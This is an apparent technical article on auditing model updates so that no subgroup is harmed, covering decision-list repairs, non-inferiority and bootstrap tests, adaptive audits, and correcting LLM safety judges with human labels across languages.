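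The result about training error applies to the average over all cases. It would extend to a group if the trees could also express a version of each round's change that applies only to that group, but small trees often can't. The proof also doesn't cover new cases. On several of the datasets, the multicalibration error on test cases fell at first and then rose. The standard version usually did best after two or three rounds, and on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants it began to overfit almost immediately. A developer therefore has to use held-out cases to choose the number of rounds, and could check the loss in every group there as well as the average.

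### Patching the old model

Globus-Harris and colleagues take the old model as the starting point and change it only where somebody has shown that a better model exists. The evidence is a "certificate of suboptimality", a pair (g, h) of a group and a model. For a current model f, the pair must satisfy

μ(g) ≥ μ and L_g(f) − L_g(h) ≥ Δ

for some positive μ and Δ. Asking for h as well as g excludes groups that are hard for any model, such as blurry images.

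The update uses h for members of the group and f for everyone else. Predictions outside the group don't change, so the overall loss falls by at least μ × Δ. If the developer accepts only pairs for which this product is at least ε, the process ends after at most L(old)/ε updates, where L(old) is the old model's overall loss. With an initial error rate of 0.30 and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 30 updates.

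The result is a decision list. The system checks each case against the group rules, starting with the most recent. The first rule that matches determines which model makes the prediction. If no rule matches, the old model makes it.

A later update for one group can still harm an earlier group that overlaps with it. Suppose young rural users, other young users, other rural users and everyone else each make up a quarter of users, and the old model has an error rate of 0.30 for all four. Someone submits a model for young users that lowers their error rate to 0.20. Someone else then submits a model for rural users that has an error rate of 0.35 for young rural users and 0.10 for other rural users.

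| | Young, not rural | Young and rural | Rural, not young | Neither | All young | All rural | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the "young" update | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the "rural" update | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.2375 |
| After the repair | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

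The rural model is a valid improvement because it lowers the error rate for rural users from 0.25 to 0.225. But it raises the error rate for young users from 0.20 to 0.275, which undoes most of their earlier gain.

To prevent this, the algorithm runs a repair step after each update. It compares the current model with every earlier version in every group on the list. If an earlier version was better for a group by enough to count as a certificate, the algorithm adds a rule to the front of the list that sends the group's members back to that version. In the example, young users go back to the version from before the rural update, which restores their error rate of 0.20. The error rate for rural users also falls, to 0.15, because young rural users no longer get the rural model.

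A repair can harm another group, so the algorithm checks again after each one. The process has to end, because every accepted repair also lowers the overall loss. Adding the model for young users again would have worked in the example, but it wouldn't always work, because other updates may have improved the group's results since that model was added to the list. A repair adds only a pointer to the place in the list where the earlier version begins, not a copy of that version, hence the name "pointer decision list".

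The repair step guarantees that no group on the list ends up more than ε/μ(g) worse than under any earlier version. This protects later gains as well as the old model's performance, but it doesn't cover groups that never joined the list. A developer can include them by running the repair check for every group in the family from the start. The proof still works because a repair for any group lowers the overall loss. The extra checks increase the data needed only logarithmically.

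The same method can handle an ordinary retraining if the developer submits the new model as h, with everyone as the group. In the opening example, where accuracy for the small group fell from 90% to 81.5%, a repair would return that group to the old model. Overall accuracy would then be 91.4%, compared with 91.0% for the new model alone. To be sure of catching this harm, the developer would have to set ε no higher than 0.05 × 0.085 = 0.00425.

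### Census experiments and bias bounties

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the algorithm on US census data from four states, with 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. They started with a deliberately crude model and proposed a decision tree trained on each group in turn. Updates often required repairs. Some repairs sent members of a racial group to a version of the whole list instead of the tree trained only on that group, because the list had become more accurate for them.

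In the Oregon income data, the error rate for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders rose when the algorithm added models for young and middle-aged people. The algorithm hadn't yet added this group to its list, so the guarantee didn't apply to it. The held-out data contained only about 110 of its members, so some of the rise may have been noise.

The order of the updates also affected the results. In the New York employment data, adding the groups in a different order changed the final overall error rate by only 0.04 points but the error rate for Black people by 6.5 points. Both lists kept the gains for each accepted group, but guaranteeing that a group keeps its gains doesn't ensure that it gets the largest gain available.

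Certificates can also come from an automatic search. Globus-Harris and colleagues train a classifier that can answer yes, answer no or defer to the current model. Its score falls by 1 when it spoils a correct answer and rises by 1 when it fixes a wrong one, so maximizing the score finds the group where positive flips most outnumber negative flips. On income data from 13 states, this search usually stopped after two to five rounds. The resulting model's average error rate on the 11 basic groups was 1.8 points higher than when the groups were added one by one, but the search did not use a list of those groups.

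In a bias bounty, an organiser who pays in proportion to μ × Δ, the group's share of users times its gain, can limit the total payout in advance, because the payments can't add up to more than the old model's loss. But this rule pays little for improvements to small groups. A gain of ten points for 1% of users earns the same as a gain of 0.1 points for everyone.

In the 2022 class bounty, one of the most successful of 36 student teams lowered its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% in 15 updates. The first two updates, for men and for women, brought it down to 17.0%. The other 13 covered smaller groups, such as estate agents and people over 62, and together lowered it by another 0.3 percentage points. Teams that combined their own ideas about groups with automatic searches did better than teams that used only automatic searches.

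Each team in that exercise improved its own copy of the model. *Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a later class in which 139 students worked on a shared model for predicting income. Eleven of the 45 teams contributed 20 accepted updates between them. The shared model's final squared error on test data was 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best model that any single team built.

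This difference is only 0.01%, and the comparison favoured the shared model, which started from a well-trained predictor while each team's own model started from a very simple one. The class showed that such a bounty can run with many participants, but also that it needs protection against automated submissions, since one team submitted 3,137 of the 6,914 pairs by brute force.

If a group's error stays high even after many people have tried to reduce it in a bounty, this suggests that the developer needs better data or more informative inputs for that group.

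### Prepend and Shaky Prepend

Tosh and Hsu independently developed the same kind of update for a setting without outside participants. Their algorithm, Prepend, takes a fixed family of groups G and a class of models H. It starts a list with the model that has the lowest average loss, then looks for a group in G on which some other model in H does better than the current list by more than a threshold. It adds that group and model to the front of the list and repeats until no such pair remains.

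If H includes the old model, the final list can't be much worse than the old model in any group, at least on the data that Prepend used. Any harm to a group creates a new pair for Prepend to add, so it needs no separate repair step. In the example with young and rural users, Prepend would add the model for young users a second time and end with the same error rates. But it only compares the list with individual models in H, so it doesn't protect a gain that came from an earlier combination of them.

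Prepend chooses every update using the same data, so it can overfit. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) reduces this problem by adding random noise to each measured gain and to the threshold. This technique, borrowed from differential privacy, limits how much any single case can influence which pairs the algorithm chooses, so the algorithm is more likely to give similar results on new data.

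For a sample of n cases, the noise improves the guaranteed error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), so reducing the error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data instead of 1,000 times. In the earlier analysis of Prepend, the smallest group in the family determined the guarantee for every group. The new guarantee for each group depends on that group's own mass, so adding a tiny group to the family no longer weakens the guarantee for larger ones.

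The guarantee is still loose for small groups. With a million cases, the excess loss is at most 0.004/μ(g), ignoring constants and logarithms. That limit is 8 points for a group with 5% of cases and 40 points for a group with 1%. Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulations, so there is little evidence yet on how much the noise helps with real data.

### Training against the old model's group losses

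Bertran and colleagues build the comparison with the old model into training. Their "group-referenced" method looks for the model h that solves

min over h of max over λ of Σ_g λ_g × (L_g(h) − L_g(old)).

The weights λ_g add up to 1 and can't fall below a small minimum. Apart from that minimum, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the group whose loss has risen most, so the goal is to minimize the largest rise. A copy of the old model would score zero, so if the new model is flexible enough to reproduce the old one, the best solution scores zero or less. With no minimum on the weights, a score of zero or less means no group's loss rises on the training data.

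In practice, the method first records the old model's loss in each group. It then alternates between training the new model on the weighted groups and increasing the weight of those whose loss has risen most. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the old losses out of the second step, although the formula requires them. Without them, the method would be ordinary minimax training, which gives more weight to groups with a high loss whether or not it has risen.)

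Bertran and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the four groups combined hair colour with the sex recorded in the dataset. They trained an old model on 40% of the training images, then added all the remaining images from one group and trained a new model on the enlarged set. They repeated this for each group. The Waterbirds experiment had four groups that combined the type of bird with the background. CIFAR-10 has ten groups, one for each type of object, and they added images from two groups at a time.

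The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the group that did worst in each update, averaged over the updates. "Sample-referenced" training compares the two models' losses on each training image instead of on each group.

| Old model's training | New model's training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Ordinary | −48.3 | −15.1 | −11.1 |
| Minimax | Minimax | −3.4 | −2.7 | −6.1 |
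| Minimax | Sample-referenced | −41.1 | −17.2 | −24.7 |
| Minimax | Group-referenced | −1.7 | −3.8 | −5.8 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −4.7 | −3.7 | −7.7 |
| Ordinary | Minimax | −7.9 | −5.8 | −6.5 |
| Ordinary | Sample-referenced | −2.9 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Ordinary | Group-referenced | −1.5 | −3.6 | −5.0 |

(The paper's summary prints −17.2 and −4.3 without their minus signs, but the individual results behind these averages are all negative.)

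On CelebA, ordinary retraining caused a loss of 48.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for the group-referenced method. Most of that difference comes from a change of objective. The old model had been trained with a minimax objective, which aims for high accuracy in the worst group, and ordinary retraining dropped that aim. Minimax training had given the old model at least 90% accuracy in every group, while ordinary training on the same images gave only 37% in the worst group. Retraining with the minimax objective limited the loss to 3.4 points, so the group-referenced method's comparison with the old model accounts for only the last 1.7 points of the improvement. On Waterbirds, minimax retraining did slightly better than the group-referenced method.

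The method has a clearer advantage when the old model was trained in the ordinary way. Minimax retraining then raises the accuracy of the weakest groups at the expense of others, whereas the group-referenced method is designed to protect every group. It reduced the largest drop in any group's accuracy from 4.7 points to 1.5 on CelebA and from 7.7 to 5.0 on CIFAR-10, but made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

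None of the averages would meet a margin of one point, even though a copy of the old model would. One likely reason is that neural networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. When this happens, the old model's loss on its training images is close to zero in every group and is a poor guide to how well it performs on new images from that group. A developer could instead measure the old model's losses on images that neither model has trained on. The same problem may explain the poor results of sample-referenced training, although its CIFAR-10 average of −24.7 includes one run in which a group lost 93.6 points.

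### What the procedures cost

The three procedures differ in what the developer has to know and keep once training is over:

| | Group membership needed for each prediction | Old model needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Yes, if the tests use the groups | Yes, if its predictions serve as tests |
| Pointer decision list | Yes | Yes |
| Group-referenced training | No | Only for the release test |

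A decision list can't protect a group defined by the true answers, such as "images that really show a 0". Group-referenced training can use such groups, as it did with hair colour in CelebA, because it needs to know who belongs to the group only for the training cases. It may also be the only option for a lender that can measure losses by race but can't use race in its decisions. If the developer uses a proxy for an unknown attribute, a decision list sends everyone the proxy misclassifies to the wrong model.

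A decision list runs only one model for each prediction, but every model it might call must remain available, along with its inputs. If a hospital stops recording an input that an old model uses, or finds a security flaw in the model, it has to find a replacement and show that the replacement does as well for any groups that depend on the old one. Correction with the old model's predictions takes more computation than a decision list, because both models have to process every case in the groups concerned.

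Group-referenced training avoids these drawbacks but gives no guarantee about new cases, so the developer has to check afterwards which groups got worse. A developer can also combine the methods by first training against the old group losses, so that fewer groups lose accuracy, and then using a decision list to send only the groups that still do worse back to the old model.

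## Testing the new model against the old one before release

Before release, a developer has to show that any harm to each group is smaller than the margin. Many audits only test whether the new model is significantly worse for a group and, if it isn't, report no harm. But a small audit can easily miss real harm. Suppose 7% of a group's cases are negative flips and 3% are positive flips, so the group's error rate has risen by four percentage points. With 100 of the group's cases, a standard test at the 5% level misses this increase about two times in three. With 5,000 cases, it almost never does. If a developer treats "no significant harm" as a pass, collecting less data therefore makes it more likely that a harmful model is released.

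### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new model. It starts from the assumption that the new model is worse for the group by at least the margin, and the group passes only if the data contradict this. The test uses the same paired loss differences (new minus old) as the sample-size calculation. If d̄ is their average over the group, the group passes if

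d̄ + z × SE < margin,

where SE is the standard error of d̄, and z depends on the accepted risk of a wrong pass (1.64 for a risk of 5%). Subtracting z × SE instead of adding it gives a lower limit. If even the lower limit is above the margin, the group fails. If the margin lies between the two limits, the group is undecided.

The table shows three of the ten groups, with a margin of two points. To keep the risk of wrongly passing any of the ten at 5%, the developer allows 0.5% for each, which gives z = 2.58.

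| Group | Cases | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in error rate (points) | Limits (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | +1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | passes |
| B | 2,000 | 200 | 80 | +6.0 | 3.9 to 8.1 | fails |
| C | 300 | 18 | 15 | +1.0 | −3.9 to 5.9 | undecided |

A standard test would find significant harm to A but no significant harm to C. It would block the update because of A, whose loss is known to be within the margin, and would not flag C, whose error rate may have risen by almost six points.

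### Several cases from the same user

Like the sample-size formula, these limits assume independent cases, and they are too narrow if users contribute several related cases each. *Beyond Point Estimates* deals with this by calculating the standard error from users instead of cases. For a difference in error rates, the formula is

SE² = Σ_users (Σ_cases of that user (d − d̄))² / N²,

where d is the loss difference on one case and N is the total number of cases. Deviations in the same direction add up within a user before the squaring, so they increase the standard error.

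Correlation between cases from the same user can change the result of an audit. Suppose group A's 40,000 cases came from 400 users with 100 cases each, and loss differences for the same user had a correlation of only 0.1. The standard error would be 3.3 times as large, and the upper limit would rise from 1.4 to 2.3 points, so the result for A would be undecided.

In simulations with 100 to 300 strongly and equally correlated cases per user, 95% intervals that ignored the correlation often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time, while corrected intervals contained it 91% to 95% of the time. *Beyond Point Estimates* also compares two models that recognise six activities from smartphone sensors, using hundreds of recordings from each of 25 people. The cheaper model's score (macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.072 lower than the reference model's, with a 95% interval of 0.047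 to 0.097. The largest acceptable drop was 0.036, below the entire interval, so the cheaper model clearly failed. A pilot study with three people had suggested a drop of only 0.015.

Treating the repeated recordings as independent would not have changed that result, but it would have made the cheaper model appear clearly better than a fixed benchmark (p < 0.001). When the analysis accounted for the repetition, p was 0.18.

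The correction works well only with enough users, no matter how many cases each one contributes. The developer also has to group cases by the largest unit that is independent of the others, for example by patient instead of by visit.

### Allowing for many groups

Dividing the 5% risk equally among the groups, as in the table, is called the Bonferroni correction. Holm's method is never stricter and often less strict. It first tests the group with the strongest evidence at 5%/10, then the next at 5%/9, and so on until one doesn't pass. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use Holm's method in *meval*, a toolbox for medical imaging that compares a model's performance between groups, including intersections. They let users set a minimum group size and warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. They test for gaps between groups and note that comparing two models on the same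 cases needs different methods.

Both corrections ignore overlap between groups, and neither works for a family with infinitely many groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, avoid these problems with the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the audit set itself. The basic idea is as follows:

1. Calculate each group's average on some metric, minus a target value.
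2. Draw a sample of the same size from the audit set, with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. Recalculate every group's value.
3. Record the largest amount by which any group's new value exceeds its original one.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the amount t that the largest excess stays below in 95% of the samples.

Subtracting t from each group's original value gives lower bounds that should all hold at once with 95% confidence. When two groups share most of their members, their values tend to rise and fall together, so including both increases t only slightly.

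This simple version fails if the family contains very small groups. The average for a group of three people varies so much between samples that it usually determines the maximum, which gives every other group the same huge allowance for error. Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each group's excess by its share of the audit set and again by its share of the new sample before taking the maximum. They undo this at the end by dividing t by the square of the group's share.

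The resulting bounds are valid but far too loose for small groups. The allowance for a group with 1% of cases is 2,500 times that for a group with half of them, although its standard error is typically only about seven times as large. To fix this, Cherian and Candès rescale each group's excess before taking the maximum, dividing it by the group's share to the power 3/2 and by the metric's standard deviation. The allowance is then inversely proportional to the square root of the group's share, as an ordinary standard error is.

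The scaling factor stops shrinking with the group below a chosen size, 1% in the examples. This keeps the maximum stable, but the allowance again grows quickly as groups get smaller. If it is 0.5 points for a group with 25% of cases, it is 2.5 points for a group with 1% and 40 points for a group with 0.25%. Rescaling also makes the bounds for the largest groups slightly looser.

For any family of subgroups with a finite VC dimension, the probability that all the bounds hold approaches the chosen level as the audit set grows. With small samples, the rescaled bounds hold somewhat less often than intended. In simulations, bounds meant to hold together 90% of the time did so in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

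### Flagging harmed groups

Cherian and Candès use a separate, more lenient procedure for flagging, because a false flag usually just leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a false certificate can expose a group to harm. The procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, instead of the chance of making any mistake.

The procedure tests whether each group's disparity is above a tolerance and calculates a p-value for each test. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most 10% × k/m, where m is the number of groups. It flags the first k groups. With 58 groups, a group flagged on its own would need a p-value below 0.0017, but ten groups flagged together would only need p-values below 0.017.

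Cherian and Candès applied this to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Of 58 groups defined by race, sex and age (another passage gives the number as 48), they flagged those whose false-positive rate was more than five points above average. Earlier work had found a high false-positive rate among African-American defendants. Among African-Americans, they flagged mainly the younger groups, but they also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

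The result differed for another metric, the reoffending rate among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk. With 90% confidence, this rate was at least 1.87 points higher for African-Americans than for white defendants. This certifies that a high-risk rating was no less reliable for African-Americans, even though COMPAS wrongly gave it to a larger share of African-Americans who did not reoffend than of white defendants who did not.

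### Turning the method into an update audit

Cherian and Candès audit one model at a time, so their method has to be adapted to test an update. The developer sets the metric to the new model's loss minus the old model's on each case, and the target to zero. The test then needs upper bounds instead of lower bounds, and Cherian and Candès describe upper bounds in an appendix. Each group's upper bound is its average loss difference plus the rescaled allowance, and the developer certifies every group whose bound is below the margin. If users contribute several cases each, the resampling should draw whole users instead of single cases.

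The theorem behind the bounds still applies, because it only requires a metric that is bounded and varies within at least one group. The proof for flagging covers overlapping groups only if the metric is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't cover them here, where the difference between two error counts can also be −1. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work anyway, and in their tests on income data that violated the proof's assumptions, the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit. A developer who wants a proven limit on false flags can use a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which divides the 10% by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of groups. For 58 groups, this lowers it to about 2.2%.

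*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resampling with a direct calculation. The method finds the smallest reweighting of the audit cases that would make the groups' averages match a hypothesis. A large reweighting is evidence against the hypothesis. In simulations with two groups and 2,000 cases, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true values about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, the fastest version ran the whole experiment in about two seconds, compared with 50 minutes for the bootstrap. However, the bootstrap in these comparisons was not rescaled, and the groups did not overlap.

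Their certification algorithm is unsuitable for a release test because it certifies a model whenever it finds no significant disparity. The supplement contains a suitable test for one group at a time, which starts by assuming that the disparity is at least a given value. If a developer uses the loss difference as the metric and the margin as the given value, rejecting that assumption certifies the group. When there are many groups, the developer can apply Holm's correction to this test.

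### Audits that choose their cases as they go

When labels are expensive, auditors often choose each case in light of earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. Standard tests aren't valid when used this way. An auditor who recalculates the p-value after every case and stops once it falls below 5% will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that remain valid however auditors choose cases and whenever they stop.

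The audit tests two hypotheses. The "model's null" is that every group above a minimum size (5% of cases in the experiments) scores at or above a threshold. Rejecting it means at least one such group scores below the threshold. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will settle, within a budget of m cases, on groups that score below the threshold. Rejecting it means the model has passed this particular audit.

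Both tests work like betting. To test the model's null, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, picks a suspect group, and bets that the model will do badly on a random case from that group. Suppose the threshold is 90% accuracy and the auditor bets as if the group's true accuracy were 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. If the true accuracy is 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, and if it is higher, the auditor loses on average. So if every group meets the threshold, no strategy for choosing groups or deciding when to stop can make the bets profitable in expectation.

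The running total is called an e-process. If the model's null hypothesis is true, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can reject the hypothesis once the total reaches 20. Four wrong answers in ten cases would be enough, because 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ is about 22.

Zhou and colleagues improve on this by adjusting the bet to the failure rate the auditor expects, and by spreading the initial money over many possible starting points, because an auditor may need time to find a weak group. They tested their methods on science questions with simulated failures in chemistry. An auditor who knew the failures were in chemistry needed only about 15 to 25 cases to expose them. In a real audit of a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes, accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor wasn't given these accuracies, but it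 came to sample mostly from the weak categories.

Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, but only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing group. In their experiments, auditors that sampled evenly from known groups, or used a search strategy fixed in advance, often passed a model with a simulated failure. They also prove that no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before case m, because an adaptive auditor might still find a failure in the remaining cases.

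A betting test can also replace the fixed-size non-inferiority test for a listed group, though this too is an adaptation. The developer starts with a total of 1, draws cases from the group at random, and after each case multiplies the total by 1 + λ × (margin − d), where d is the loss difference and λ is the size of the bet. If the true harm is at least the margin, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the developer can certify the group when the total reaches 20.

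Suppose the margin is two points, 10% of cases switch between correct and incorrect, and the group's true loss hasn't changed. With λ = 0.2, certification then takes about 1,500 cases on average. This is far more than 20 because ruling out a small harm takes more cases than exposing a large one. If a group is still undecided, the developer can keep adding cases until the evidence is strong enough, whereas doing so would invalidate a standard test.

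### Releasing the update only where it helps

If an update harms some groups, the developer may still want to release it for others. The usual way to find those other groups is data splitting, which uses one part of the data to choose a region of inputs and the rest to test the update on that region. *Chiseling* (Cheng, Spector and Janson, 2025) describes a more efficient method, designed for questions such as which patients benefit from a drug.

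The analyst starts with the whole population as the candidate region and looks at the results for an initial random sample of cases. The analyst uses these results to predict where the benefit is lowest and cuts a thin slice off the region there. Each cut reveals the results for the cases in the slice, which the analyst uses to improve the predictions before cutting again. The analyst has not yet looked at the results for the cases left in the region, so those cases are still a fair sample of it.

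At any stage, the analyst can use part of the 5% error allowance to test whether the region's average benefit is above a cutoff, stopping at the first success. Later tests correct for the earlier ones. The chance of reporting a region whose average benefit is at or below the cutoff is at most 5%. In one simulated trial with 1,500 cases, the region's average benefit times its size was 38% higher with chiseling than with data splitting, each at its best setting.

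To apply the method to an update, the developer can define the benefit as the old model's loss minus the new model's and set the cutoff to zero. The guarantee is exact in samples of any size if the outcome is yes or no. To get a yes-or-no outcome from error counts, the developer can use only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, count a positive flip (the new model is the one that is right) as "yes", and set the cutoff to one half. A region that passes has more positive than negative flips, so its error rate has fallen.

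The guarantee covers only the region's average, so some groups in the region may still be worse off. Returning a harmed group to the old model can also harm an overlapping group, as repairs to a decision list can. Suppose that older men, older women, younger men and younger women each make up a quarter of users. The new model's accuracy is 10 points lower for older men, 6 points higher for older women, 12 points higher for younger men and 4 points lower for younger women.

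| | Men | Women | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model for everyone | +1 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| New model for younger users only | +6 | −2 | +4 | 0 |

Returning older users to the old model ends the harm to them, but it leaves women as a whole two points worse off because older women lose their gain. The mixed system therefore has to pass the no-harm test for every group, just as a new model would.

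### The release decision

The developer should fix the loss, the group family, the margins and the accepted risk before scoring either model. If the total risk is 5%, split equally between two possible audits, a reasonable rule is:

1. Release the new model for everyone if every group passes the non-inferiority test at a risk of 2.5%.
2. If any group fails or is undecided, choose a region for partial release and use the old model elsewhere. Release this mixed system if every group passes on a fresh audit set, again at a risk of 2.5%, and the region shows a gain on average.
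3. Otherwise, reject the update and keep the old model for everyone.

Neither audit needs a correction for the number of groups, because release requires every group to pass. The developer does need corrected limits, such as the bootstrap bounds, to certify groups individually. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can then release the model for the certified groups without a second audit.

Under this rule, the update in the first table doesn't qualify for full release, because B fails and C is undecided. The developer could keep both groups on the old model, which would leave their losses unchanged, and test the mixed system on fresh cases. With more data, the new model might eventually pass for C, but B needs a better model.

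## Measuring safety failures of language models group by group

The release tests assume that the developer knows whether each model was right on each case. There is no answer key for whether a language model's response is safe, because a request for help with debt or a medicine has many acceptable answers. Developers have to assess each response individually, usually with a second language model known as an LLM judge. The audit then records the judge's verdict, which may be wrong.

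Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. If the old and new models each fail on a prompt 10% of the time, one run of each shows a negative flip with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, even though the failure rate hasn't changed. Drawing several answers per prompt reduces this noise, but the developer then has to treat them like several cases from the same user. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) drew ten answers per question when comparing answers in different languages.

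The groups may be languages, dialects, age bands, users in distress or kinds of request. A program can recognise the language from the prompt, but few systems record a user's age or distress, so the developer needs a proxy based on the conversation. The proxy should use only what the user wrote, because if it also used the model's answers, the same group would contain different cases for the old and new models. In a long conversation, even the user's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers, so a paired comparison needs a fixed opening or script.

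### How an imperfect judge distorts the comparison

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is r, then

share flagged = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 0.50% + 0.99% = 1.49% of answers when the true failure rate is 1%, and 1.00% + 0.98% = 1.98% when it is 2%. The failure rate doubles, but the flagged share rises by only a third, or 0.49 points. With a margin of half a point, the update would pass even though it raised the failure rate by twice the permitted amount, and collecting more cases wouldn't help.

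If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the apparent change is the true change multiplied by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

a quantity called Youden's J. Here J is 0.49, so the developer could allow for the judge by shrinking the margin from 0.5 points to 0.245. Detecting such a small change takes more cases, and rare failures already require large samples.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is good. When 1% of answers are failures, the judge in the example agrees with perfect human labels 98.5% of the time, while a judge that never flags anything agrees 99% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave nearly every answer the same label, such as "safe", which raised their agreement with each other without making them reliable.

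### Errors that depend on the language or the model

Suppose the new model opens its harmful answers with a warning, and this lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.2. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, the flagged share falls from 1.49% to 1.38%, so the update looks like an improvement. If instead sensitivity stays at 0.5 but the new model's style lowers the judge's specificity from 0.99 to 0.98, the flagged share rises from 1.49% to 2.48%, even though the true failure rate is still 1%.

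*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. They ran two open-weight models in ten languages and had people check an LLM judge's verdicts. When the people and the judge disagreed, it was most often because a warning at the start of an answer had misled the judge into accepting the harmful content that followed.

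The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Kiswahili was one of those four, so the judge's errors didn't depend only on how much training text was available in a language. The exact figures are uncertain because most languages had only a few annotators.

A language model that judges safety well in English may be a poor choice for other languages. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another, and that a model's general knowledge in a language didn't predict how well it judged safety in that language. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that rely on a check in English or report one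 figure for several languages combined.

Even if a judge has the same error rates for both models within each language, using the same margin for every language protects some languages less. If J is 0.49 in one language and 0.20 in another, a one-point rise in the true failure rate appears as a rise of 0.49 points in the first and 0.20 points in the second.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

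If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

r = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / J.

For the new model in the first example, this gives (0.0198 − 0.01)/0.49 = 2%. The correction dates from 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate the two error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both that sample and the test set.

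When failures are rare, the correction is very sensitive to specificity. If the developer assumed a specificity of 0.985 instead of 0.99, the corrected rate in the example would fall from 2% to 1%.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of answers if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows, using biology questions with known answers, that reusing one set of error rates for every model can fail badly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected judge rated it 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased that apparent deficit to 33.0 points. The judge's error rates differed between the two models, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

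Separate human labels for each model gave the right direction. Fiedler used them in a method called PPI++, which estimates a rate as

human-labelled rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged in the test set − share flagged in the sample).

When the judge is useless, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone. PPI++ estimated that Gemma was 14.9 points ahead, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The interval still excludes the true difference of 4.8, so a judge this poor can distort even the better method. On mathematics questions, where the judge was more accurate, the interval contained the true difference.

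A developer can evaluate an update by applying PPI++ to the paired differences between the old and new models. People label both models' answers to a random sample of prompts from each group, and the judge scores both models on many more prompts. This allows for the judge making different errors on each model and in each language.

A weak judge doesn't save much human work. At a true failure rate of 2%, the judge in the first example would reduce the number of human labels needed by about a quarter with PPI++, even if it scored an unlimited number of answers. The 1978 correction, using a random sample of labels, would have about three times the variance of an estimate that ignored the judge. A better plan is to use about a tenth of the labels on flagged answers and the rest on a random sample of unflagged ones, which reduces the number of labels needed by about 40%. Half of the failures are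 among the unflagged answers, and only human readers can find them.

Human labels are imperfect too. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured agreement on safety labels with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.67 between human annotators and about 0.64 between humans and the judge. The developer therefore has to write down what counts as a failure and how annotators will settle disagreements before comparing two models.

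### Harmful answers and needless refusals

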